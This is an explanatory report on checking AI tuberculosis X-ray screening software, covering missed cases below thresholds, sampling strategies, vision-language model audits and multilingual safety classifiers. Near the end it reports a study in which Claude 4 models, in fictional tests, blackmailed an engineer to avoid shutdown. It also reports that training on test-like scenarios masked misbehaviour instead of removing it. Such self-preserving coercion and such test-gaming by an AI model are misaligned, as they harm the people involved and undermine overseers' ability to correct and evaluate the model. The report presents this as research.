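| 25 (two weeks) | 88 | 37.5% | 2 of 32 | 23 |
| 28 (almost eight months) | 7,994 | 32.6% | 15.2% | 49 |
| 32 (about four months) | 5,658 | 24.7% | 17.4% | 42 |

Overall, the study reports 14,739 people screened and 633 cases, a yield of 4.3%. (The three rows add up to only 13,740 people, which would make the yield 4.6%.)

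These are good results for a screening programme, and the team had checked its reasons for raising the threshold to 32. Only 1.5% of the people tested with scores from 28 to 31 had TB, compared with 3.5% of those with scores from 32 to 35. But after raising the threshold, the programme no longer routinely tested people with scores from 28 to 31. If a later update had moved more people with TB into that range, the team would have had little chance of noticing.

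The data also cannot show how many people with TB scored below 28. Carnimeo and colleagues report a sensitivity of 96% at a threshold of 28 and 97% at 32, but they calculated both only among people above the threshold. The higher sensitivity at the higher threshold is a warning sign, because raising a threshold cannot increase sensitivity in the same group of people.

While the threshold was 28, 5,386 people scored below it. Sensitivity would be 96% if 0.3% of them had TB, 88% if 1% did and 78% if 2% did. The higher rates are plausible, since the programme was finding TB in almost 5% of the people it screened, about seven times the share in Uganda.

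The programme also took sputum from anyone with symptoms such as a cough of at least two weeks, whatever their score, so it tested some people below the threshold. But all 633 cases in the published totals come from people above the threshold. The study gives results for only 53 people just below it, with scores from 24 to 27. One of them (1.9%) had TB, a slightly higher rate than among people just above the threshold. With so few people, the true rate could be anything from almost zero to about 10%, and people tested because of symptoms probably had a higher risk than others with the same score.

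The researchers also interviewed ten health workers and five managers and officials between January and April 2023. Some staff had noticed possible misses. One rated their confidence in the software at 70 out of 100 because it cleared some X-rays that looked abnormal to them. Another wanted to test people below the threshold to check for missed cases, but added that "it uses resources, so maybe not". Radiologists could overrule the software and refer someone it had cleared.

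Others accepted missed cases as unavoidable with any method, reasoning that people with TB would keep having symptoms and be diagnosed later. That is reasonable for a patient with a cough who lives near a clinic, but less convincing for people without symptoms, who made up 26% of cases in the Philippines' 2016 national survey, or for Tondo's many temporary workers, who may move away before they are diagnosed.

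### The programme in Delhi

A much larger programme in Delhi has the same gap in its data. The Indian Journal of Tuberculosis published the programme's results in August 2026, and The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026) reports the main figures. Between July 2025 and March 2026, teams held 3,566 screening camps in 349 slum clusters and X-rayed 168,568 people aged 15 and over, with or without symptoms. Software from Qure.ai flagged 18,377 of them (10.9%). Of those flagged, 16,866 completed a molecular test, which confirmed TB in 877.

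The programme therefore found 5.2 cases per 1,000 people screened, and 5.2% of its tests were positive. Of the people flagged, 92% completed a test. If TB was as common among the 1,511 who did not, about 79 of them had it. The programme can estimate this loss because it knows who these people are.

It has no such estimate for the 150,191 people the software did not flag. If 0.1% of them had TB, the programme missed 150 cases and the software's sensitivity was about 85%. At 0.3%, it missed about 450 and sensitivity was 66%. (Both figures leave out the flagged people who were not tested.)

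One could check this against an outside estimate of how common TB is. The Union's *Accelerating an end to TB in urban India*, a page by one of the organisations behind the project, puts Delhi's prevalence at 747 per 100,000. At that rate, about 1,260 of those screened would have had TB, and the programme would have found 70% of them. But the estimate covers all of Delhi and may include TB outside the lungs, which sputum tests and chest X-rays often miss. People who come to a screening camp may also differ from their neighbours. This comparison could reveal a very large failure, but not a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 75%.

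### Cases that the laboratory misses

Some of the people a programme counts as false alarms do have TB. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* followed people in South Africa who lived with a TB patient. Everyone had an X-ray, a routine sputum test and more intensive sputum testing, whatever their symptoms or score. A single routine Xpert test found only seven of the 23 people with TB. Among people who scored above common thresholds but tested negative at first, 30–35% turned out to have TB, either on the more intensive testing or during follow-up.

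Because everyone in this study had the tests, it could also measure how many cases the software missed. At the recommended thresholds, the products' sensitivity ranged from 57% to 87% across all 23 cases. These figures are rough because there were so few cases, but they suggest that a programme should not assume 90% sensitivity.

Eneogu and colleagues describe a simple follow-up in the Nigerian screening project. Of 225 people who scored at least 80 on CAD4TB but had a negative Xpert test, the project reached 173 about eight months later. The follow-up identified eleven cases of TB: four people tested positive, six had already been diagnosed elsewhere and one had died of it. Some may have developed the disease after the screening. The project responded by having a clinician review everyone who scores 80 or more, regardless of the Xpert result.

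Following up high scorers costs relatively little because there are few of them and their risk is high. This corrects for the laboratory's mistakes, but it doesn't find the cases the software missed, because those people scored low.

### Testing a sample of unflagged people

The most direct remedy is to test a random sample of the people with low scores. *Beyond overall accuracy* says that checking a threshold requires either this or testing everyone, unless the analysis can correct for the missing results in another way. If a programme tests one in 50 unflagged people, each case it finds represents about 50 cases among all unflagged people.

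The sample size depends on how many unflagged people there are for each case the programme finds. As a rough guide, a sample 27 times that number should contain about three cases if the software's sensitivity is 90%, and about nine if it is 75%. A sample of this size is large enough to warn that the software may be missing too many cases, but too small to measure its sensitivity precisely.

| Programme | Unflagged people per case found | Tests in the sample | Compared with tests already done |
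|---|---|---|---|
| Manila, threshold of 28 | 14 | 370 | 14% |
| Uganda, threshold of 0.1 | 115 | 3,100 | 43% |
| Delhi | 171 | 4,600 | 27% |

At WHO's planning price of $13 per test, the sample would cost about $5,000 in Manila, $40,000 in Uganda and $60,000 in Delhi. Manila could have afforded this check, which would have answered the main question its data leave open. Where TB is rarer, a programme could spread the tests over a year and use days when the laboratory has spare capacity, but a sudden fall in sensitivity could then go unnoticed for months.

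Choosing people by their symptoms can't replace a random sample, because it misses people with TB who feel well. It isn't necessarily cheaper either. In Uganda, 17,876 of the people who scored below 0.1 reported at least one symptom, more than twice the number of people the study tested.

The Stop TB Partnership guide mentions two ways to use fewer tests, both of which it says need more research. One is to test only people who score close to the threshold. This finds more cases per test but would miss people with TB who have very low scores, such as the tenth of cases that scored below 5 in Scott and colleagues' South African communities. A compromise is to test a larger share of people near the threshold and a smaller share of the rest, then weight the results accordingly. The second way is to pool sputum from several people in one test and retest them individually only if the pool is positive.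 This could avoid most of the tests when nearly everyone is negative, but pooling may dilute a weak positive sample so much that the test misses it.

False positives from the laboratory test are a more awkward problem, because they make the software look worse than it is. If the test wrongly gives a positive result for one healthy person in 1,000, a sample of 3,100 low scorers would include about three false positives, as many as the true cases expected at 90% sensitivity. Programmes should repeat any positive test in this group before counting it as a miss. Some misses also go uncounted, because many healthy people cannot cough up sputum and the test overlooks some real cases.

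A new programme can avoid partial verification for a while by testing everyone in a pilot, as *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* recommends. The pilot gives a sound starting point but does not detect changes that come later.

### Surveys and statistical models

Most national prevalence surveys also test only some participants, so they can miss cases too. In Uganda's national survey, 36,012 of 41,154 people gave no sputum because they had no symptoms and a normal X-ray. *Accuracy and Incremental Yield of the Chest X-Ray in Screening for Tuberculosis* leaves them out and reports that X-rays and symptoms together had 100% sensitivity. No other result was possible, because only people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray were tested. The survey confirmed 160 cases, so even if only 0.1% of the untested people had TB (about 36 people), sensitivity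 would be 82%.

Research that tests people regardless of their symptoms or X-ray results suggests that TB with no visible signs on an X-ray can be common. According to the University of Cape Town's *Take TB testing to the community to detect asymptomatic cases* (2025), 80% of the participants with TB in one project had no symptoms, and more than half of these had X-rays with no trace of active disease. Software cannot reliably detect TB that doesn't show on an X-ray, whatever threshold it uses.

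Keter, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases*, tried to fill the gap with latent class analysis, one of the methods that Vanobberghen and colleagues applied to the Lesotho survey. They used the rural South African survey that Fehr and colleagues also studied. Each person could have up to five results: symptoms, a radiologist's reading, a CAD4TB score, Xpert Ultra and culture. The chance of any pattern of results is

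P(pattern) = P(TB) × P(pattern if TB) + P(no TB) × P(pattern if no TB).

The model estimates the prevalence and error rates that best explain how often each pattern occurs. It must also allow for tests that make the same mistakes. For example, a radiologist and the software look at the same image, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between an X-ray and a culture.

Of the 9,869 people in the analysis, 4,942 had laboratory results, 1,427 qualified for a test but did not have one, and 3,500 did not qualify. The table shows the model's estimates for CAD4TB version 7 at a threshold of 18.28, depending on how the researchers accounted for the people without results.

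| People without laboratory results | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 97% (89–99.5%) | 55% |
| Assumed negative | 97% (90–99.5%) | 65% |
| Estimated, with the tests working equally well in them | 89% (55–98%) | 65% |
| Estimated, with TB allowed to be harder to detect in them | 89% (79–97%) | 65% |

Keter and colleagues prefer the last version, because tests probably miss a larger share of the TB in people who seem healthy. They tried it on simulated data in which the equivalent of the CAD score had a true sensitivity of 86.9%, and the method estimated it at 82.9% (interval 74% to 90%). This supports the method, but the researchers had to choose how common TB was among the simulated people who went untested.

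Treating the laboratory results as a perfect reference and filling in the missing ones with a standard imputation technique gave a sensitivity of only 72%. Estimates for the same software, threshold and people therefore ranged from 72% to 97%, depending on the method. In the preferred model, about 15% of all cases were among people who did not qualify for a test, but the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 36%.

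None of those 3,500 people had a laboratory test, so the model had no direct data on them. Keter and colleagues recommend that future surveys test a random sample of this group. A routine programme would find the method even harder to use, because it usually has no radiologist's reading or culture and almost no laboratory results below the threshold. A few hundred randomly chosen tests would probably improve the programme's estimate more than a better model would.

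### Rerunning stored images and watching the scores

A programme can detect some causes of missed cases without testing anyone new. For example, it can rerun the stored X-rays described earlier after every update or change of settings. If the software flagged 90 of 100 stored cases before an update and flags 75 afterwards, the software must have caused the drop, because the images are the same. The programme can also see which 15 people dropped below the threshold and how far their scores fell.

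Cases found in a random sample of unflagged people would be especially valuable in the stored set of X-rays, because the set needs people with TB who scored low. Even a good set cannot reveal a change in the patients or the X-ray machine, because its images predate the change.

Programmes can also track everyone's scores, including those below the threshold, at no extra cost. A new machine that lowers all scores by ten points would be obvious within a few days. Fainter disease would not, because if 0.5% of people have TB, even a large fall in their scores hardly changes the overall distribution. These checks therefore work best together:

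| Cause of extra missed cases | Stored images | Distribution of scores | Random sample of unflagged people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New software version | Shows it at once | Usually shows it within days | Shows it slowly |
| New X-ray machine | Cannot show it | Usually shows it within days | Shows it slowly |
| Fainter disease | Cannot show it | Rarely shows it | Shows it slowly |

Where health services keep good records, a programme could also check the TB register a year later for people the software did not flag. The study of older people in a Chinese county, described earlier, checked its software in much the same way. This needs no extra laboratory tests, but it misses people who move away or are never diagnosed, and it includes some who fell ill only after their X-ray.

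## Do general-purpose models cope better with the same task?

A CAD product learns one task from X-rays its maker has collected, while a vision-language model learns from a very large number of images paired with text, and users can then give it new tasks by describing them in words. This more varied training might make a model less sensitive to a change of country or X-ray machine. The fairest test would be to run these models and commercial CAD products on the same X-rays with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

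The closest evidence is an audit of public images. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad, 2026) tested four vision-language models on 12,200 X-ray records from four datasets. OpenCLIP was trained on general images from the web, BioMedCLIP on figures and captions from biomedical articles, CheXficient on chest X-rays, and Google's MedSigLIP on medical images from several specialties. Only OpenCLIP is general-purpose in the full sense, since the other three are medical models, though not built specifically for TB.

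### How a sentence becomes a classifier

Each of these models turns an image into a list of numbers and turns a sentence into another list of the same length. Training brings the two lists closer together when the sentence describes the image. To make a TB classifier, a user writes one sentence for TB, such as "a chest radiograph with tuberculosis", and one for its absence. The model measures how similar the X-ray is to each sentence and converts the difference into a score between 0 and 1:

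score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−scale × (similarity to TB text − similarity to non-TB text)))

The scale is a fixed number that the model learned in training. Suppose it is 50, and an X-ray has a similarity of 0.30 to the TB sentence and 0.28 to the second sentence. The score is then 0.73. If the user rewords the second sentence and its similarity rises to 0.31, the score for the same X-ray drops to 0.38. The score shows only which of the two descriptions fits the image better and, as with CAD, is not a probability of disease.

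In their main analysis, Akhtar and colleagues averaged four sentences describing TB and four describing its absence. They also tried four other pairs of sentences, without retraining the models or choosing the wording based on its results.

### Healthy lungs make the task look easy

The table shows how well the scores separated TB images from different kinds of images without TB, using the main wording.

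| Model | Montgomery: normal X-rays | Shenzhen: normal X-rays | TBX11K: healthy people | TBX11K: people with other illnesses | VinDr-CXR: pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXficient | 0.969 | 0.950 | 0.865 | 0.725 | 0.466 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.976 | 0.907 | 0.953 | 0.647 | 0.331 |
| BioMedCLIP | 0.890 | 0.813 | 0.872 | 0.611 | 0.334 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.610 | 0.623 | 0.602 | 0.527 | 0.535 |

The two TBX11K columns use the same 200 TB images, and each adds 800 images without TB, so they differ only in whether the people without TB are healthy or sick. Replacing healthy people with sick ones lowered the AUC by 0.075 to 0.306. OpenCLIP's AUC fell the least, but it was already low with healthy people.

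The three medical models did even worse on the VinDr-CXR images, which come from two Vietnamese hospitals. MedSigLIP had an AUC of 0.918 for distinguishing TB from X-rays showing no abnormality, but only 0.331 for distinguishing it from pneumonia. An AUC of 0.331 means that a randomly chosen pneumonia image gets a higher TB score than a randomly chosen TB image about two times in three. Results were similar for lung tumours. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that the scores may partly reflect how abnormal a lung looks in general, though they did not test this. The wording of the non-TB sentences may also contribute, because one of them describes a normal X-ray, which a lung with pneumonia does not resemble.

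CAD products also raise more false alarms among people with other lung diseases, as the Lima hospital study showed. Most clinic patients without TB are ill with something else, so the results for sick people are a better guide to triage than the strong results for Montgomery and Shenzhen.

### Keeping sensitivity by flagging almost everyone

To test whether thresholds transfer, Akhtar and colleagues found the threshold that gave each model 95% sensitivity on 6,600 TBX11K training images. They then applied it unchanged to four other sets of images. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity:

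| Tested on | CheXficient | MedSigLIP | BioMedCLIP | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery | 97% / 86% | 91% / 94% | 88% / 74% | 93% / 8% |
| Shenzhen | 93% / 76% | 87% / 75% | 85% / 53% | 98% / 4% |
| TBX11K validation | 93% / 16% | 92% / 48% | 94% / 27% | 96% / 3% |
| VinDr-CXR | 98% / 35% | 94% / 42% | 91% / 28% | 93% / 10% |

Sensitivity stayed at 95% or more in only four of the 16 transfers, and two of those four used OpenCLIP, the model worst at recognising TB. In Shenzhen, OpenCLIP flagged 328 of the 336 TB images but also 312 of the 326 normal ones, so a programme could get the same benefit by testing everyone without the software.

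This happens with OpenCLIP because its scores barely separate images with TB from those without. On the training images, about 92% of those without TB and about 88% of those with TB scored between 0.607 and 0.725. To catch 95% of TB cases, the threshold has to be below nearly everyone's score. A threshold that low will probably keep its sensitivity in a new place too, because few people there will score below it either. The researchers also tried thresholds that gave 95% specificity on the training images. Specificity held in 11 of 16 transfers, but sensitivity was never above 45%, and OpenCLIP found none of the TB cases in Montgomery.

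The loss of sensitivity was also smaller than the count of four in 16 suggests. The other 12 results were between 85% and 94%, and in nine of them the 95% confidence interval included the target. A threshold set to give exactly 95% on one sample will fall slightly short on about half of new samples by chance alone. Three of the four models missed the target even on the TBX11K validation images, which come from the same dataset as the training images. By comparison, CAD4TB lost at least 29 percentage points of sensitivity in South Africa when used with thresholds taken from Ho Chi Minh City.

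Specificity changed far more. CheXficient's threshold cleared 86% of the images without TB in Montgomery and 16% of those in the TBX11K validation set. Half of the people without TB in the TBX11K set had other illnesses, which can explain at most part of the difference. Even if every image the model cleared there came from a healthy person, it would have cleared only 32% of the healthy people. Healthy lungs must therefore have scored higher in TBX11K than in Montgomery, because of the people, the machines or the way the images were prepared.

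A model can also have acceptable overall figures and still fail completely on one disease. On VinDr-CXR, CheXficient detected 98% of TB cases with 35% specificity, which some programmes might accept. At that threshold, it classified only one of the 210 pneumonia images and none of the 73 lung tumour images as TB-free.

### Changing the question

The wording of the prompt is part of the classifier in a vision-language model, whereas users of a CAD product cannot change the question the software answers. Akhtar and colleagues compared the main wording with the four alternatives for every model on three datasets. The AUC changed significantly in 21 of the 48 comparisons, after correction for multiple testing.

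Changing the wording sometimes changed the AUC substantially. On the TBX11K validation images, CheXficient's AUC was 0.835 with the wording "chest radiograph findings are compatible with pulmonary tuberculosis", but 0.622 with the wording that TB "is present on this chest radiograph". The same change raised OpenCLIP's AUC from 0.462 to 0.692. No wording was best for every model, and averaging the scores from all five wordings raised the AUC in only five of 12 cases. Some wordings contrasted TB with a normal X-ray and others only with the absence of TB, so they differed in meaning as well as phrasing.

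The study did not test whether a threshold chosen with one prompt wording still works with another. Because the score depends directly on the wording, a programme would be wise to recheck the threshold whenever the prompt changes, as it would for a new software version.

### Does broad training help?

The best evidence for broad training comes from a comparison with a narrow model. Akhtar and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 5,280 TBX11K images, 480 of which showed TB, and averaged its scores over five training runs. Its AUC on the TBX11K validation images was 0.999, far higher than any of the vision-language models scored. On Shenzhen and Montgomery it fell to 0.629, while MedSigLIP reached 0.907 and 0.976.

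The researchers also looked for near-duplicate images across the datasets, which could distort such a comparison. They removed all 313 suspected near-duplicates and retrained the network. On the remaining images, its AUC rose from 0.633 to 0.733 in Shenzhen and from 0.627 to 0.678 in Montgomery, so the gap narrowed but did not close.

A model with broad medical training transferred much better than one trained on a single dataset. This does not show that it would transfer better than a CAD product, because a network trained on 480 examples of TB is a poor substitute for commercial software. The fully general model, OpenCLIP, did no better than the ResNet-50 on the new datasets, so the advantage seems to come from training on many medical images.

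Even that advantage is uncertain. CheXficient's training data included VinDr-CXR, and outsiders can't fully check what data the other models were trained on. All four datasets were public before the developers described these models, so the other models may have been trained on some of them too. Montgomery has only 58 TB images. The study was also retrospective, and the datasets don't use a common laboratory standard to determine who has TB. VinDr-CXR's labels, like those in the Thai evaluation of CAD4TB, are based only on what radiologists saw.

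### Other chest X-ray models at new hospitals

Studies of other chest diseases use more images and show some of the same problems. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven kinds of network on each of four large datasets, three from the United States and one from Spain. The networks looked for five conditions, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart, as well as X-rays with no finding. Rafferty and Rajan chose thresholds on images from the training hospital and kept them fixed elsewhere. In most of the new settings, sensitivity was very high and specificity was very low.

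Rafferty and Rajan describe this pattern as miscalibration, but new thresholds would not have fixed the worst cases, because the networks ranked the images so poorly. One network trained on images from a Boston hospital had an AUC of 0.879 there but 0.501 on images from Stanford Hospital, which is about as well as chance would do. The same researchers trained a separate model to guess which dataset an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right. Networks can therefore pick up clues about the hospital, which may be useless or misleading at the next one.

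Performance does not always collapse this way, even between the same two datasets. A network that Rafferty and Rajan trained on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUC of 0.516 on the Stanford images. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) reports that a similar network, also trained on NIH images, had an average AUC of 0.824 on Stanford images, compared with 0.857 on NIH images. The two studies covered different findings and prepared their images differently. One took its Stanford labels from a program that read the written reports, and the other took them from a panel of radiologists. Any of these differences could affect the AUC as much as the move between hospitals.

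In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, the networks still ranked X-rays well at a new site, but their original thresholds no longer worked reliably. With the threshold set at the NIH, one network found 42% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) there but only 0.8% at Stanford, or one case in 121. Its AUC for oedema at Stanford was still above 0.82, so the drop came mainly from the threshold. Sensitivity rose for other findings. A second network's sensitivity for collapsed lung tissue, for example, went from 50% to 70%.

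The study mainly aimed to find out whether staff can use a heatmap to tell when the model is wrong. Most CAD products show one, and a reader might reasonably distrust a result if the bright area lies outside the lungs. The researchers measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and how confident the model was, meaning how far its score was from the threshold.

Confidence separated correct from wrong flags only moderately, with an AUC between 0.61 and 0.69. Adding the heatmap measure raised the AUC by at most 0.011. For one network at two hospitals in Hanoi, it made errors harder to detect, because well-placed heatmaps were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi. These were research networks, so the heatmaps in commercial products could be more useful. Until someone tests those in the same way, a plausible heatmap is a poor reason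 to trust a score at a new site.

Another response is to build the software from local images. In *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*, Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2026) developed a Thai product, Inspectra CXR version 5, with 874,858 X-rays from one Bangkok hospital. They tested it at a fixed threshold on images from that hospital and 13 others in Thailand. Several of the researchers work for Perceptra, which makes the software.

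| Results for TB | Bangkok hospital | 13 other Thai hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.983 | 0.945 |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.9% |
| Specificity | 95.3% | 92.6% |

These are good results, although radiologists set the labels and the test included no laboratory results. Even with local training, the same threshold worked less well at other hospitals in the same country, where the software missed 15 of every 100 TB cases instead of nine. Chamveha and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity across all nine conditions to where the thresholds were set, not to weaker ranking. But for TB, sensitivity and specificity both fell, which the thresholds alone cannot explain, so the ranking must have become worse too.

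### Assistants that answer in words

The models in the audit by Akhtar and colleagues produce scores, while most people know general-purpose AI as an assistant that answers questions. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes one of the audited models, MedSigLIP, as the part that interprets images inside MedGemma, Google's medical assistant model. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* recommends using MedSigLIP alone to sort images without generating text. The audit therefore used MedSigLIP for a suitable purpose, but its results do not show how well MedGemma would do.

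We found no published test of GPT, Gemini, Claude or MedGemma on TB X-rays, though one may exist. The closest we found is a test of a specialised model that writes X-ray reports. *Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence Model for Creating Radiology Reports for Chest Radiographs* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 800 images from two public TB screening datasets. The model's reports had 95.2% sensitivity and 86.7% specificity, judged against radiologists. The Montgomery and Shenzhen datasets together contain exactly 800 images, so the test probably used them, with mostly healthy people as the comparison group.

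The model's reports were right about TB in 90.8% of cases, compared with 93.4% and 91.3% for two radiologists working alone. But the model located the abnormality correctly in 63.3% of cases, compared with 79.8% and 77.9% for the radiologists. The radiologists would have accepted most of its reports on normal X-rays without changes, but only 52% and 37% of those on abnormal ones. Hong and colleagues conclude that the model needs human oversight.

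Researchers have tested well-known assistants on other chest X-ray tasks:

| Study | Assistants tested | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Güzel, Özenbaş and Koç (2026), in *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* | GPT-4o, Claude 4, Gemini 2 | Finding air around the lung |
| Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi (2026), in *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* | GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Finding tubes and catheters |
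| Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Diagnosis* | GPT-4, GPT-5, MedGemma | Showing where an abnormality is |

The first of these tested the assistants on more than 10,000 X-rays. They raised few false alarms but missed many cases, so the researchers advise against using them to rule the condition out. Companies have since replaced several of these models with much stronger ones, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants. They also provide no direct evidence about TB.

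A model's accuracy alone may not show that it used the X-ray. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then repeated the questions with another patient's X-ray. If the correct answer is the opposite for the new X-ray, a model that was right the first time should change its answer. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B did so only about half the time. LLaVA-Med-7B, an older medical model, answered yes to every question.

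The study also included a text-only version of MedGemma. It scored 91.8% on 452 questions where the correct answer was always yes, because it answers yes to most questions. OpenCLIP's high sensitivity can mislead in the same way, since a model that flags everyone scores well on a test containing only people with the disease. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%. These models are small or openly available, so stronger assistants may use the image better, but the swap test would work on them too.

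An assistant that answers only yes or no is also harder to adjust for screening. A programme can lower the threshold in CAD, but it cannot see the threshold behind a yes-or-no answer. Rewording the question might shift that threshold, but by an unknown amount, and perhaps in a different direction for the next model. To use an assistant as they use CAD, these programmes would need a graded score that stays the same when they submit the same X-ray twice. They would then need laboratory results to set the threshold.

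## Which lessons hold for general-purpose AI, and which do not?

The evidence on TB software suggests three lessons for other kinds of AI. Users cannot tell from an average score how well a system will work for a particular group or place. They should therefore test it where they plan to use it, and test it again when something changes. They should also look for errors that ordinary use does not reveal. These lessons apply at least partly to general-purpose AI such as large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can attempt almost any task described in words. How far they apply depends mostly on whether anyone can check the model's answers.

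### One threshold across eleven languages

The closest parallel to CAD is the safety classifier, a model that classifies messages as harmful or harmless. Companies use these classifiers to moderate posts and screen requests to chatbots. Like CAD, many of them score each item and flag any that reaches a threshold, but companies move them between languages as well as countries.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five openly available systems on sentences in eleven languages. Some sentences look hateful but are harmless, such as one that quotes an insult in order to object to it. Others express hatred without slurs or insults. The table covers three of the systems. Each cell gives the share of harmless sentences flagged, the share of hateful ones missed, and the AUC.

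| Language | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52% / 42% / 0.52 | 26% / 9% / 0.84 | 61% / 1% / 0.87 |
| French | 42% / 54% / 0.53 | 30% / 12% / 0.80 | 63% / 5% / 0.79 |
| Portuguese | 58% / 25% / 0.62 | 26% / 12% / 0.82 | 64% / 4% / 0.82 |
| Arabic | 44% / 52% / 0.56 | 29% / 63% / 0.59 | 69% / 16% / 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 58% / 19% / 0.64 | 20% / 77% / 0.54 | 57% / 40% / 0.54 |

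The toxicity classifier used a threshold of 0.5 in every language, but its typical score for a harmless sentence ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. As a result, it missed more than half of the hateful sentences in French and flagged more than half of the harmless ones in Portuguese. The shared threshold is partly responsible, but setting a separate threshold for each language would help little, because the classifier ranks sentences so poorly that a new threshold would mostly exchange one kind of error for the other.

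Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard have a different problem. In Arabic and Hindi, they did only slightly better than chance and hardly better than a smaller version of Qwen3Guard. Across the other nine languages, each had an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the smaller model. The gap between languages was therefore wider for the more capable models. Native speakers who labelled the sentences one at a time averaged 86% accuracy in Arabic and 92% in Hindi, so the sentences were readable.

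The larger Qwen3Guard flagged a smaller share of harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, but it missed 77% of hateful sentences in Hindi. A report that covered only false alarms would make Hindi speakers look like the best-served group. A TB laboratory can be misled in the same way when a software update reduces its workload by missing more cases.

These percentages probably overstate the errors in ordinary use. The test sentences are deliberately difficult, and developers designed Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. All three researchers have ties to a company that sells software for detecting harmful behaviour, although they did not test its products.

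Other classifiers make the opposite mistake and flag too much. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that its safety classifier raises more false alarms in every non-English language group than in English. At a single threshold, the smaller version missed about 2% of harmful content on average outside English, compared with 9.5% in English, but wrongly flagged about 24% of harmless content. For Indian languages, the developers propose adding more harmless text to the training data. A TB programme in this position would first try a higher threshold, because the miss rate is low enough to accept a few more misses in return for fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would not work for the larger version in Southeast Asian languages, where both kinds of error are high.

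A user therefore cannot predict which error to expect just from knowing that a language has little training data. The CAD results were similar, in that different products performed poorly in different countries.

Some differences in measured error rates between languages are due to chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with the same true error rate of 10%. The gap between the best and worst languages averaged 9.2 percentage points with 100 test cases per language and 4.6 points with 400. In the real tests, the share of hateful content that the larger Qwen3Guard missed varied by 69 points between languages, much more than the 24 points expected by chance. Its false alarm rate varied by 11 points, which is about what chance would produce.

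A company can list the languages it serves, but not every task people will give a general-purpose model or every way they will phrase their requests. Good results in each language would therefore still leave most uses untested. The model may also answer the same request differently each time, so testing each request once would miss the inconsistency. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that safety responses were least consistent in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili.

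### Training for the test

When a general-purpose model behaves badly in a new situation, its developer usually has to retrain it, because there is no threshold to adjust. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers think the main cause was that most of the models' safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the test scenarios the models acted on their own and used software tools.

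Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that resembled the test and showed the model behaving well. This reduced its rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

Training on scenarios similar to the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this approach can make a problem harder to detect without solving most of it.

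A different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text, even though these examples look much less like the test. The resulting model also did better on an automated audit. These are one company's experiments, mostly on older models, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

TB programmes face a milder version of this problem when they choose and test a threshold on the same X-rays, but they can find the error by testing on new X-rays from the same clinic. Testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 on new scenarios of the same kind would not expose its problem, because the model does well on those. To check whether training has worked, a developer needs tests that differ in kind from the training examples.

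### Recurring local validation

Researchers often check medical software through external validation, which means testing it on data from outside the place where it was developed. A product that passes on one or two outside datasets can gain a reputation for working everywhere. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that so few tests cannot justify that reputation, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time.

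Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, propose that a hospital first test the software on its own past records. The hospital would then run the software in silent mode, recording the output without showing it to staff, and compare the output with what happened to the patients. If necessary, it would adjust the model using the data it had collected. It would repeat the tests for as long as it used the software.

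They also argue that good results everywhere can be suspicious. Some models use information about how a hospital works as well as about the patient's body. If a model predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, that would need explaining, because the patients, care and records differ so much. Local tests can also measure how staff respond to the software, which tests on an outside dataset cannot.

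The proposal is mainly about models that predict one thing. A hospital might be able to retrain such a model on its own patients, but it usually cannot retrain a large language model that it reaches through a company's servers. Most local changes to how the language model is used therefore have to go into the prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each request.

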